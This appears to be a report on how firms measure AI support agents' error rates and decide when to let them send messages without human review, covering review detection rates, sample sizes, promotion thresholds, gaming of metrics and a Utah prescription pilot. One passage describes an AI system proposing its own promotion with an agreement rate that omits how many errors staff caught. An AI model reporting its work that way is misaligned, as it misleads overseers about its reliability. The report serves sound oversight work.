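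Choi and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on exam questions, grouping a model's answers by the model's confidence. The weighted estimates were accurate even though the confidence scores weren't. But the groups differed greatly in size, and splitting 200 checks equally among them gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, compared with 2.46 when larger groups got more checks. A firm can therefore use an agent's confidence to help choose which drafts to grade, as long as people do the grading.

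### Correcting for the errors reviewers miss

Coding the edits gives the share of drafts in which reviewers caught a material error, *c*, which equals *e* × *d*. A firm that has measured its detection rate with planted errors can divide by it:

*e* = *c* ÷ *d*

In the running example, reviewers find errors in 3% of drafts and catch 75% of errors, so the estimated error rate is 3% ÷ 75% = 4%. If they instead caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimate would be 5%, with a range of 4.3% to 6% from uncertainty in the detection rate alone. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the estimate would be 22%.

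This method takes little extra work because the edits already exist, but it is accurate only if planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 60% of planted errors but only 42% of real ones, so the true error rate would be 7.1% rather than 5%.

The correction can also fail when the drafts that are hardest to review have the most errors. Suppose a queue has 900 simple drafts with 10 errors, of which reviewers catch 9, and 100 complicated drafts with 30 errors, of which they also catch 9. The true error rate is 4%. If the firm plants errors in randomly chosen drafts, most will be in simple ones, and reviewers will catch about 84% of the planted errors. Dividing the 18 real errors they caught by 0.84 gives about 21 errors, or an estimated error rate of 2.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that a correction for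 online posts can go wrong in the same way if the riskiest or most widely seen posts are also the hardest to label. A firm can reduce the problem by calculating the correction separately for simple and complicated drafts.

It is also possible to skip the coding and solve the acceptance formula for *e*:

*e* = (1 − *f* − *A*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Reviewers in a draft queue play the same role as the screening test, because they also make mistakes when they judge drafts.

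The estimated error rate is very sensitive to the needless edit rate, *f*, which planted errors don't measure. With an acceptance rate of 95% and a detection rate of 60%, the estimate is 3.5% if *f* is 3%, 1.8% if *f* is 4%, and an impossible −0.9% if *f* is 5.5%. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because one of the judge's error rates rested on only three human labels.

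The formula is also least reliable for the teams that most need it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes good output from bad, which here means that *d* − *f* is small. A one-point error in the acceptance rate shifts the estimate of *e* by about 1.2 points at the first firm in the table and by 5.3 points at the second.

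Choi and colleagues worked out when correcting an imperfect judge takes fewer human labels than grading a random sample directly. They tested 56 pairs of language models, in which one model answered text questions and the other judged the answers. The correction took fewer labels in only six pairs. With the rates in the running example, their formula implies that a firm would need almost six times as many drafts of known quality to correct the acceptance rate as to estimate *e* by grading. That is a good reason to grade drafts directly and use *c* ÷ *d* as a check on the result.

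No correction works if the reviewers never record a problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. When no failures are recorded, *c* is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of zero for any detection rate above zero and is undefined if the detection rate is also zero.

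The check failed conversations only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored the conversations for quality, but its scores didn't affect whether they passed. In a later set of 220 conversations, all passed, although the model noted a suspected bug in 125. The log of a draft queue can miss errors in a similar way if reviewers report bad drafts in a chat channel and the log records only what they clicked.

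### Comparing drafts with independent replies

The firm can also run a shadow comparison, in which the agent drafts a reply that nobody sees until the support worker has answered the customer, and someone then compares the two. This avoids anchoring because the worker writes the answer without seeing the draft.

In Freshdesk's shadow mode, by contrast, the draft appears as a private note in the ticket, so the worker can read it before replying. Freshdesk suggests a trial of, for example, two weeks, in which staff review the draft on every ticket and compare it with the final reply. This protects the customer because a person sends every message, but the final reply isn't independent of the draft. If the draft gives the wrong returns deadline and the worker copies it, the draft and the reply match, so the comparison misses the error.

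*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this effect. Nine eye surgeons answered questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a model's draft. They edited only 34 of 144 drafts, or 24%. One surgeon left in advice that patients could wash their hair after one week, although he would have told them two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". His edit record suggests he agreed with the advice, but a reply he wrote without seeing the draft would have shown that he didn't.

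Anchoring can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them. When the researchers scored the model against these people's labels, its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher on some labels than when they scored it against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. The effect should be smaller for less subjective questions, such as whether a customer's parcel arrives on Thursday, than for questions closer to those in the experiment, such as whether a complaint deserves a goodwill payment.

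Independent replies have a problem too, because two good replies can differ. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, clinicians matched one another especially poorly on whether to include some content, scoring 7% for treatment plans and 6% for advice on what to do if things got worse. Some clinicians thought this advice burdens patients more than it helps them.

The human reply can also be wrong. Sharma and colleagues had other doctors rate the surgeons' answers without knowing how each had been written. Fourteen of the answers written from scratch were rated harmful, compared with seven of those the surgeons edited from drafts. The answers written from scratch were also much shorter, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a firm that treats its staff's replies as correct will blame the agent for some human mistakes.

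A grader therefore has to judge both replies against the facts, without knowing which is the agent's. Suppose 60 of 200 pairs differ in substance. The agent is wrong in 12 of them, the support worker is wrong in eight, and both replies are acceptable in the other 40. Counting every difference as an agent error would give an error rate of 30%, but the 12 actual errors in these pairs amount to only 6% of the 200. The grader should also check some of the 140 matching pairs, because both replies may rely on the same outdated help article.

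This comparison usefully measures the staff as well as the agent. In the example, the staff's error rate is at least 4%, so an agent at 6% is somewhat worse than the people it would replace, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Amit RG recommends scoring staff on the same cases, arguing that an agent held to a standard the staff don't meet will never launch. Richpanel sells such agents and benefits when firms launch them, but the point is fair.

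Amit RG also notes that shadow tests are limited because an agent can draft a message without sending it but can't issue a refund without moving the money. If a reply depends on such an action, the firm can compare what the agent proposed to do, but it won't learn whether the action would have worked.

### When no graded draft has an error

A firm may grade 50 drafts and find no material errors. That doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *e*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drafts are all sound is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

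upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drafts graded, none with an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the true rate were above the limit, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the sample is too small to show that. For samples of more than about 20 drafts, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of drafts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free drafts.

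The calculation is valid only if someone checked each draft well enough to find any material error. If graders catch 80% of errors, the upper limit for 300 drafts rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. The correction can be much larger for ordinary approvals. If reviewers approve 300 drafts in a row without a change but catch only 13.6% of errors, the upper limit is 7.3%. If they don't read the drafts at all, no number of approvals sets a limit. Zhang and colleagues' automated check passed 100 conversations in a row that contained 23 known defects. If each pass had been a careful grade, those results would have implied a limit of 3%.

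### What widens the uncertainty

The limits in the table also assume that every graded draft is a separate piece of evidence. Drafts from the same template often aren't. If a template contains the wrong returns deadline, every draft based on it will probably be wrong, and if the template is right, grading ten copies adds little to grading one. The usual adjustment for such clusters is:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

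Here *m* is the number of drafts per template, and *ρ* measures how strongly errors cluster within templates. It is 0 if errors in drafts from the same template are unrelated, and 1 if those drafts are always all right or all wrong. With 300 error-free drafts from 30 templates and a *ρ* of 0.3, the effective sample is 81 drafts and the upper limit is 3.6% rather than 1.0%. With a *ρ* of 1, the effective sample is 30 drafts and the upper limit is 9.5%. The firm can't estimate *ρ* from a sample with no errors, so it has to assume a value or grade drafts from more templates.

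Several grades of the same draft also form a cluster. Cao and colleagues collected 306 ratings for each AI system, but these covered only 51 messages, and their statistical model accounted for repeated ratings by message and by clinician. A firm that treated 306 error-free ratings of 51 drafts as independent would report an upper limit of 1.0% on the error rate instead of 5.7%. Ratings by the same reviewer form a cluster too. A test that splits a hundred planted errors between two reviewers mostly measures how careful those two are, and the rest of the team may be quite different.

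The rate of rare, severe errors is especially hard to estimate. T-Tech's graders found critical errors in 0.7% of conversation segments. At that rate, a random sample of 50 segments has a 70% chance of containing none. If one draft in 1,000 discloses another customer's address, even a random sample of 300 drafts has a 74% chance of missing it. Amit RG suggests testing the agent on a separate, hand-picked set of risky cases, such as requests for money and exceptions to policy. This is a good way to discover that the agent can make a severe error, but the results can't be reported as an error rate because the cases aren't a random sample.

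Testing many categories at once makes it likely that some will look good by luck. Suppose a firm grades 50 drafts in each of 20 categories, all with a true error rate of 5.8%. Each category has a 5% chance of showing no errors, but the chance that at least one does is 64%. To keep the overall chance of promoting a category to automatic sending by luck at 5%, the firm would need to require 100 error-free drafts per category instead of 50. Alternatively, it can grade a fresh sample from the categories that did best.

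Repeated checks have a similar effect over time. Suppose a firm grades 50 new drafts a week and promotes the agent after the first week with no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 3% has a 22% chance of passing in any one week, but a 91% chance of passing at least once in ten weeks. Over those ten weeks, graders would find about 15 errors in 500 drafts, which is strong evidence that the rate isn't close to zero. The firm should therefore pool the results from all weeks, or decide beforehand how many checks it will make and set a stricter limit for each.

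If the firm improves the agent between checks, it can no longer pool the results, because the earlier drafts came from a different system. Suppose graders have found no errors in 300 drafts, but the firm changed the prompt after the first 200. Only the last 100 count, so the upper limit on the error rate is 3% rather than 1%. Those 100 also need to be new messages. If the firm rewrote the prompt to fix particular failures and then tested it on the same messages, a good result may show only that it fixed those cases. Amit RG recommends setting aside a fifth of the test cases and never using them for tuning.

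For financial firms, Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that invalidate earlier results from those that require a partial retest and those that have no effect on the claim. A new model, or a change to the software around it, would normally invalidate earlier results if it could alter the behaviour the firm tested. A new email signature probably wouldn't. Firms may not know when a change has happened, because suppliers update models on their own schedule and other staff edit the help articles the agent uses. The log should therefore record the model, prompt and help-article versions behind each draft.

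A new model can also make the measured detection rate outdated, even if the reviewers haven't changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a judge's error rates can carry over from one model to another only if the judge performs equally well on both. A newer model may make fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradictory dates, so that most of its remaining errors are ones reviewers can find only by opening the order record. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of its errors, and dividing by the old detection rate would underestimate how often the new agent's drafts are wrong.

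## Setting the threshold for promotion

Once a firm has estimated how often an agent's drafts are wrong, it has to decide how low that rate must be before the agent can send messages without review. Vendors, analysts and developers have published rules for setting this threshold, but none of them comes with a record of how promoted agents performed afterwards, so these sources don't show whether the rules work.

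### Published rules

A May 2026 article on software operations proposes giving an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its actions of a given type without changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, describes this threshold as "stated, not measured". The review cites one controlled study in support of widening an agent's authority step by step, but that study didn't test a cutoff. It found that developers were less willing to delegate when they didn't understand what the agent was doing.

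Some rules count clean runs instead. Newlin (2026) wrote *When to Let Your AI Employee Act Without Review* for Viktor, a company that sells an AI assistant for workplace chat. Newlin recommends ten consecutive runs without a material correction for internal tasks and twenty for anything an outsider will see, but would keep reviewing customer emails however long the streak.

*Earned Autonomy* describes a support agent that a developer built for a hackathon. AI judges score each conversation, and a type of action, such as refunds, moves up a tier when its pass rate is high enough. *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, recommends a limit on the modification rate only for legal work on contracts. For risk and compliance work, it suggests at least 98% agreement with human reviewers.

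| Source | Measure | Threshold | Minimum sample | Stays under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article reviewed by Jarmak | Approvals without changes, per type of action | About 95% | None given | Irreversible actions and those with wide effects |
| Newlin | Runs without a material correction, per task | 10 in a row (internal) or 20 (external) | The same 10 or 20 | Customer emails, payments, published content, mass updates to records |
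| Nylas | Wrong messages during draft-only use | None | 14 days, then a comparison on 100 real messages | Money, contracts and legal positions |
| Langfuse | Difference between drafted and sent replies | "Mostly unchanged" in every category | None given | None named |
| *Earned Autonomy* | Pass rate from AI judges, per type of action | 90% for one-click approval, then 95% for acting alone | 8 scores, then 12 | None permanently |
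| IDC | Lawyers' changes to AI work on contracts | Below a limit the firm sets, with no missed material obligations | A "statistically significant" volume | Anything outside the activity measured |

IDC recommends that an AI agent in customer service exceed the human baseline for requests resolved without a transfer to a human, and judge accurately when to escalate. A draft queue can't show how many requests the agent would resolve without a transfer, because a person handles every conversation until the agent is promoted.

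Macha, which sells AI for support teams, recommends having the AI write internal notes for one to two weeks, then drafts for two weeks, and send messages automatically from the second month, one category at a time. Time alone is a poor measure of evidence, since two weeks could produce thousands of drafts or only a dozen.

The most formal rule comes from Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*. They divide an agent's outputs on one skill into equal blocks and calculate the share of each block that needed human correction. The agent can move up a tier only if the latest share is lower than three blocks earlier and below a fixed limit. It must also pass an automated quality score, where one exists, and a person must approve the change. Weber and Taneja give no value for the block size or the limit, and their pilot tested output quality rather than the promotion rule.

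The requirement for improvement excludes an agent whose reviewers have found nothing to correct for months, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. It can also let through a mediocre agent whose correction rate is falling because its reviewers are gradually losing interest. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this risk and recommend regular checks with planted errors.

### What error rates the rules could miss

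The table below assumes that reviewers catch every error and never make a needless change, which favours the rules. The upper limit is the 95% limit used earlier for samples of graded drafts. The last column gives the chance that an agent that gets one draft in ten wrong still passes.

| Rule and sample | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance that an agent with a 10% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
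| 95% unchanged, from 20 drafts | 22% | 39% |
| 95% unchanged, from 200 drafts | 8% | 1% |
| 10 clean runs | 26% | 35% |
| 20 clean runs | 14% | 12% |
| 14 clean days, 2 drafts a day | 10% | 5% |
| 14 clean days, 200 drafts a day | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 12 perfect scores from 4 conversations | 53% | 66% |

The *Earned Autonomy* rule is weaker than its percentages make it look. Its AI judges give each conversation three scores, for resolving the issue, using the right tools and following policy, so twelve scores come from only four conversations. At that sample size, only a perfect record meets the 95% threshold, because eleven out of twelve is 92%. But four good conversations are very little evidence for letting an agent issue refunds alone.

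Newlin's rule has a different weakness. A correction resets the count to zero, but the agent can try again any number of times. An agent that is wrong in 20% of runs will need about 42 runs, on average, to produce ten clean ones in a row. That would take most of a year for a weekly report, but a busy support queue could get there in a morning.

Inattentive reviewers make all of these rules easier to pass. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, an agent that is wrong in 20% of runs has a 76% chance of completing its first ten runs without a reviewer catching an error.

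Nylas' rule can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the volume of mail. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a 24% chance of getting through 14 days without an error in a mailbox with two drafts a day. An agent that is wrong once in 1,000 drafts has only a 6% chance in a mailbox with 200 drafts a day. The rule would probably reject the second agent and might accept the first, even though the first is wrong 50 times as often.

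Jarmak recommends first identifying what difference in performance would change the decision, then working out how many observations it takes to detect it. Suppose a firm would accept a 1% error rate but not 3%. It could grade 310 randomly chosen drafts and pass the agent if they contain at most four material errors. An agent with a 3% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing, while one with a 1% rate would have about an 80% chance. If the firm allowed no errors in the 310 drafts, the agent with the 1% rate would have only a 4% chance of passing.

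### A published pilot

Few organisations publish both the rule they used to promote an agent and what happened next. The closest detailed case involves prescriptions rather than messages. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system in Utah that renews prescriptions under a temporary waiver of state rules.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides a pilot of AI prescription renewals into three phases. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it takes effect, and then they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but doesn't set a minimum. In the Utah Department of Commerce's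 *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials say the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but they don't give a number either.

Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

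The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks because, as Fierce Healthcare describes the process, the second physician saw only cases that the first hadn't approved, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also have sent a sample of approved renewals to a second physician. According to State of Utah slides, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible, but two clinicians can agree and both overlook the same drug interaction.

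The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The sample size supports that objection, because even if careful reviewers found no serious errors in 250 renewals, one per patient, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and the state had begun an independent review. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the earlier agreement rate will no longer describe the system in use. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the draft agreement requires a review of every decision. With 1,000 renewals and a 1% error rate, a full review would cover about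 ten errors and a 10% sample about one.

### A threshold based on costs

None of these rules comes with a reason for requiring 95% rather than 90%. A firm can derive its own threshold by comparing the cost of review with the losses that review prevents. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one message and *L* the average loss when a faulty message reaches a customer.

Without review, the expected loss per message is *e* × *L*. With review, the firm pays *c* and still loses *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on the errors that reviewers miss. Review is therefore worth its cost when:

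*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of the agent's drafts contain a material error, each faulty message sent costs $50, and a review takes 90 seconds at $30 an hour, or $0.75. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, they prevent $0.90 in losses per message, so the review pays for itself. If they catch 13.6%, they prevent only about $0.14, which is less than the review costs.

| | Careful review | Poor review | No review |
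|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, *d* | 90% | 13.6% | – |
| Cost of review per message | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0 |
| Expected loss per message | $0.10 | $0.86 | $1.00 |
| Total per message | $0.85 | $1.61 | $1.00 |
| Faulty messages per 1,000 | 2 | 17 | 20 |

A firm with poor reviewers would save $0.61 a message by promoting the agent, even though its agent is no better than the one at the firm with careful reviewers. The calculation correctly counts a review that catches almost nothing as a waste of money, but it also makes promotion easier to justify when a firm reviews badly. Promotion becomes cheaper once the error rate falls below 1.7% with careful reviewers, compared with 11% with poor ones.

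The rule needs two additions. First, it should compare promotion with a more careful review, as well as with the review the firm has now. In this example, careful review is the cheapest of the three options. The firm could spend up to another $0.15 a message on it, perhaps to show reviewers the order record beside the draft, before promotion became cheaper.

The other addition is a ceiling on *e* × *L*, the expected loss per message once nobody reviews the drafts. One reasonable ceiling is the expected loss per message when the firm's staff write replies without the agent. If staff make a material error in 1% of replies and their errors cause the same average loss as the agent's, the ceiling is $0.50 a message. The agent's expected loss of $1.00 a message would exceed it at both firms.

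The firm should compare both the best estimate of the error rate and its upper limit with the ceiling. Four errors in 310 graded drafts give an estimate of 1.3%, or about $0.65 a message, but the upper limit is 2.9%, or about $1.47. To be confident of staying below $0.50, the firm would need about 300 graded drafts with no errors, or a larger sample with a few.

*L* is usually the least certain number in the calculation. In the example with careful reviewers, review is worth its cost if a faulty message costs more than $41.67, and few firms can estimate the cost of a wrong email that precisely. A firm should therefore try a low and a high value, and treat the question as unsettled if they lead to different decisions. It should also include the customer's losses in *L*. A wrong delivery date may cost the firm nothing but still harm a customer who takes the wrong day off work because of it.

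Promotion also saves less than *c* per message, because the firm still has to pay people to grade a sample of sent messages. If grading costs $0.10 when averaged over all sent messages, promotion saves $0.65 per message rather than $0.75.

### Separate limits by severity

An average loss can obscure how much of the risk comes from rare, severe errors. Suppose the 2% error rate consists of minor errors in 1.9% of drafts, costing $10 each, and severe errors in 0.1%, costing $810 each. The expected loss per message is still $1.00, but $0.81 of it comes from the severe errors, which occur in one draft in 1,000, and only $0.19 from the minor ones.

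A firm that grades 300 drafts will probably find none of these severe errors, so it would estimate the expected loss at about $0.19 a message and promote the agent. It therefore needs a separate limit for each level of severity, and enough evidence to test each one.

For example, a firm might tolerate minor errors in 3% of messages, major errors in 0.5% and critical errors in 0.05%. To be confident of meeting the last two limits, it would need 598 graded drafts without a major error and 5,990 without a critical one. In a category with 300 messages a month, collecting 5,990 drafts would take 20 months, and the firm would almost certainly have changed the agent by then. Jarmak likewise concludes that, for rare, serious failures, a clean record can't justify promotion if a firm can't realistically collect enough observations.

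IDC's threshold allows no critical overrides (human corrections of serious errors) during the measurement period. Even one, such as a correction to a draft that would have sent a customer's address to a stranger, is a good reason to withhold promotion, whatever the acceptance rate. But an absence of critical overrides is weak evidence of safety, because reviewers may have missed serious errors.

Grading disagreements by severity is useful even when there are too few to estimate a precise rate. In Utah, Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to rate cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed. After about three months, the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The ratings are more informative than an agreement rate alone, although the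 company assigned them itself.

### Messages that always need review

Some messages should stay under review however good the agent's record is. Switch Labs' *Resolve Tickets Before an Agent Ever Opens Them* describes support software that excludes chargebacks, legal threats, injuries, press enquiries and negotiations from automatic sending. The Utah pilot excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment.

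In *Earned, Not Configured*, the blogger shyanming suggests that a firm's policy should set the most autonomy a type of action can ever have, and the evidence should determine how much it has now. Keeping these decisions separate prevents a long run of good results from gradually weakening an exclusion that the firm made because of the consequences of an error.

Practitioners disagree about whether agents should send customer emails on their own. Newlin excludes all of them because nobody can unsend an email. Nylas would still let an agent send order confirmations and routine status replies. Nylas' position seems more reasonable, because whether the firm can undo an email's consequences matters more than whether it can unsend the email. A second email may fix a wrong delivery date if the parcel is still a week away, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's address.

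A firm that excludes messages by topic also needs to check what each draft commits it to, because a harmless question can produce a risky answer. A customer might ask when a parcel will arrive, and the agent might reply that it is lost and offer a refund. Numeo's *Auto-Supervised mode (semi-auto)* describes such a check in software for freight dispatchers. A classifier examines every outgoing draft, sends the routine ones and holds any that make a commitment. The classifier will make mistakes too, so the firm should grade a sample of the drafts it lets through.

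### Using the agent's confidence score

A firm can also promote part of a category by sending only the drafts in which the agent is most confident. Switch Labs' software automatically sends replies whose confidence scores are above a threshold of 90% to 98%, depending on the type of reply, and holds the rest for a person.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a material error. The firm sets a threshold that 700 drafts meet, seven of which contain errors. The error rate among automatically sent messages is then 1%, and the expected loss is $0.50 a message instead of $1.00. Reviewers get the other 300 drafts, which have an error rate of 4.3%. The firm saves most of the review time, and its reviewers focus on the drafts most likely to contain errors.

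This works only if higher scores mean fewer errors. A score of 95% isn't necessarily a 95% chance of being right, and even if it were, a 5% chance of a $50 loss would mean an expected loss of $2.50 a message. Scores are also likely to fail when the agent has been misinformed. If a help article gives an outdated returns deadline, the agent may find a perfect match for the customer's question and confidently repeat the wrong date.

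The firm can test the threshold by grading a random sample of the drafts that meet it. If the firm changes the threshold because of the results, it needs a fresh sample to test the new one.

Confidence shouldn't override an exclusion. Nylas recommends human review of refund answers even when the agent has found a help article that matches the question with high confidence. shyanming similarly argues that confidence describes how an output sounds, while risk depends on the action's consequences.

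### How a target changes the numbers

Once staff know which number gets an agent promoted, they have reasons to reach it without improving the drafts. shyanming presents this incentive as an advantage, because staff will want to keep good records if the records lead to faster work. But it also encourages them to keep records that make the drafts look better than they are.

A team can raise the acceptance rate by having the agent draft only the easy replies. Suppose reviewers send 97% of 800 simple drafts unedited and 62% of 200 complicated ones, for an overall rate of 90%. If the team has the agent skip complicated messages, the rate rises to 97% and passes a 95% threshold, although no draft has improved. Skipping them is legitimate if staff keep handling complicated messages after promotion, but the 97% rate is misleading if the firm then lets the agent answer everything in the category.

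A team can also divide a category until some parts pass by luck. If it splits delivery questions into 20 narrow groups, each with a 10% error rate, about seven will pass a test that requires ten clean runs on the first try. The team can then describe those seven as the areas where the agent performs well.

Pressure on reviewers is harder to see in the log. In the running example, 4% of the agent's drafts contained errors. Reviewers caught 75% of these and needlessly changed 10% of sound drafts, so 87.4% of drafts went out unedited. Suppose a manager asks reviewers to edit only when necessary. They now needlessly change only 3% of sound drafts, but they also become reluctant to question drafts and catch only 40% of those with errors. The unedited acceptance rate rises to 95.5%, and the number of faulty messages reaching customers rises from 10 to 24 per 1,000.

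Reviewers may have reasons to push the rate up or down. Someone who is tired of approving delivery replies may stop editing them so that the category leaves the queue. Someone who expects to lose their job once the agent can send messages on its own may edit more than necessary.

A firm can reduce these problems by using the acceptance rate only to choose which categories to investigate, and basing the promotion decision on blind regrading by people who gain nothing from the result. The firm should also define the categories, exclusions, sample size and pass mark before anyone sees the results, and report how many incoming messages got no draft. A team could still influence the graders, but only deliberately, whereas reviewers under pressure can raise an acceptance rate without anyone intending to cheat.

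### Who approves the promotion

A person should approve each promotion, as Weber and Taneja, *Earned Autonomy* and shyanming all require. shyanming adds that the firm should name the person and record the reasons in an audit log, as it might when giving an employee access to important systems. Otherwise anyone who can edit a configuration file can promote the agent.

In some designs, the software itself proposes the promotion. IDC describes an AI system that reports processing 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days, of which staff modified 15, a 98.8% agreement rate. It then offers to handle routine exceptions independently. IDC calls the 15 changes low-value adjustments, but the system's message doesn't include what share of errors staff caught. If the 15 were corrected errors and staff had caught only 13.6% of all errors, there would have been about 110 errors, a rate of 9%. If staff approved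 the system's work without checking it carefully, a manager who accepts the proposal without asking about those checks repeats their mistake on a larger scale.

Senior managers can also push a launch ahead of the evidence. Salesforce says its executives told the team building its own customer service agent that the team was being too conservative. The team then replaced extensive testing and gradual rollout with rapid changes based on live use. It reported needing less debugging than it had expected, but Salesforce sells such agents and has an incentive to present the results favorably.

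The person who signs should therefore not have a bonus or sales target that depends on automation. In Utah, Doctronic supplies the data, and the state decides whether the pilot proceeds and can modify or cancel it. That separation is valuable even though the company's own physicians produced the first results. Inside a firm, the head of customer support might propose a promotion, and someone responsible for complaints or compliance might approve it.

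Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only to people who can see the relevant evidence and stop the action in time. For a draft queue, the signer therefore needs to see the graded sample, the planted-error results and the exclusions, and to be able to return a category to review without waiting for an engineer.

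## Checking the decision once messages go out unreviewed

Once an agent sends messages without review, nobody accepts or edits its drafts, so the firm can't check its decision with the acceptance rate that justified it. It needs other evidence. The easiest to collect comes from customers, but they usually know less than reviewers about what the right answer was.

### What customers do after a wrong answer

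Langfuse recommends replacing edits with two kinds of signal. Conversation signals, such as a request for a human, come from the chat. Outcome signals, such as a reopened ticket, come from the ticketing system days later, and Langfuse considers them stronger. Because both kinds vary by topic, it advises comparing each category with its own history.

Front reports different metrics once its agent, Autopilot, sends messages by itself. Front's *Autopilot report* covers conversations resolved and handed off, time and replies to resolution, and customer satisfaction. *New Autopilot, Copilot, and Smart QA reporting improvements* (2026) describes a breakdown by topic, added in March, that lets a manager follow one message category. But the draft metrics count replies and the resolution metrics count conversations, so 80% before promotion isn't equivalent to 80% after it.

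Front's *Conversations resolved by Autopilot* counts a conversation as resolved if no staff member sent a message in it, even if someone closed it by hand. A conversation can therefore count as resolved when Autopilot gave the customer the wrong returns deadline and the customer believed it and left. Front's *Handed off conversations* counts cases where a staff member replied after Autopilot did. Some of those follow an error, and in others Autopilot was right to hand a hard question to staff.

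Other vendors also have trouble interpreting a customer's silence. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* describes a "soft" resolution, which the software records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a feature request from one of Intercom's customers, objects that it isn't safe to assume from this that the problem is solved. Even people who confirm a resolution may later discover that it was wrong. The request is for Intercom to count new conversations that the same person opens within a set time, as well as reopened ones. This would catch more failures, but would still miss those where the customer phones, gives up or never notices.

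Customers, like reviewers, catch only some errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages contain a material error, half the recipients of those messages notice, and a third of those who notice write back. The firm will learn of roughly three of the 20 errors. Customers will report even fewer of the errors in their favor, such as a promised refund that the firm doesn't owe, until the firm refuses to pay.

T-Tech's trial of its referral agent allows a rare check on customer ratings and requests for a human, because expert graders measured quality at the same time. For eight days, Stoianov and colleagues randomly assigned customers to the agent or an older scripted bot. Graders found at least one error in 25.9% of the bot's interactions and 9.3% of the agent's. Yet the average customer rating was slightly lower for the agent (4.38 against 4.45, a difference that could be chance), and customers asked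 for a human in almost exactly the same share of conversations. Only 8.8% of the agent's conversations received a rating at all. A firm relying on ratings would have missed that the share of interactions with errors fell by nearly two-thirds, and might well miss a rise of the same size.

The rate of repeat contacts within 48 hours did reflect the difference in errors, falling from 34.1% to 28.9%. But most of the bot's extra errors were actions unrelated to what the customer needed, which people tend to notice. Customers given a wrong but plausible date might not have made contact again.

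### Grading a random sample after sending

The firm can avoid depending on customers by having people grade a random sample of sent messages, using the same definition of a material error as before promotion. If they grade 100 messages a week and the true error rate is 2%, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the rate is 0.5%, the chance is 39%, so graders will find no errors in most weeks. Over four weeks, the chance of finding at least one rises to 87%.

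Finding one error isn't a reason to reverse the decision, because even an agent with a tolerated error rate of 1% will have at least one error in 63% of weekly samples. The firm needs an error limit that an acceptable agent rarely reaches and an unacceptable one usually does. If it accepts an error rate of 1% but not 3%, as in the earlier example, it could set the limit at ten errors in 400 messages, graded over four weeks. An agent at 3% has a 76% chance of reaching the limit in the first four weeks and a 94% chance within eight. An agent that stays at 1% has about a 10% chance of reaching it within a year.

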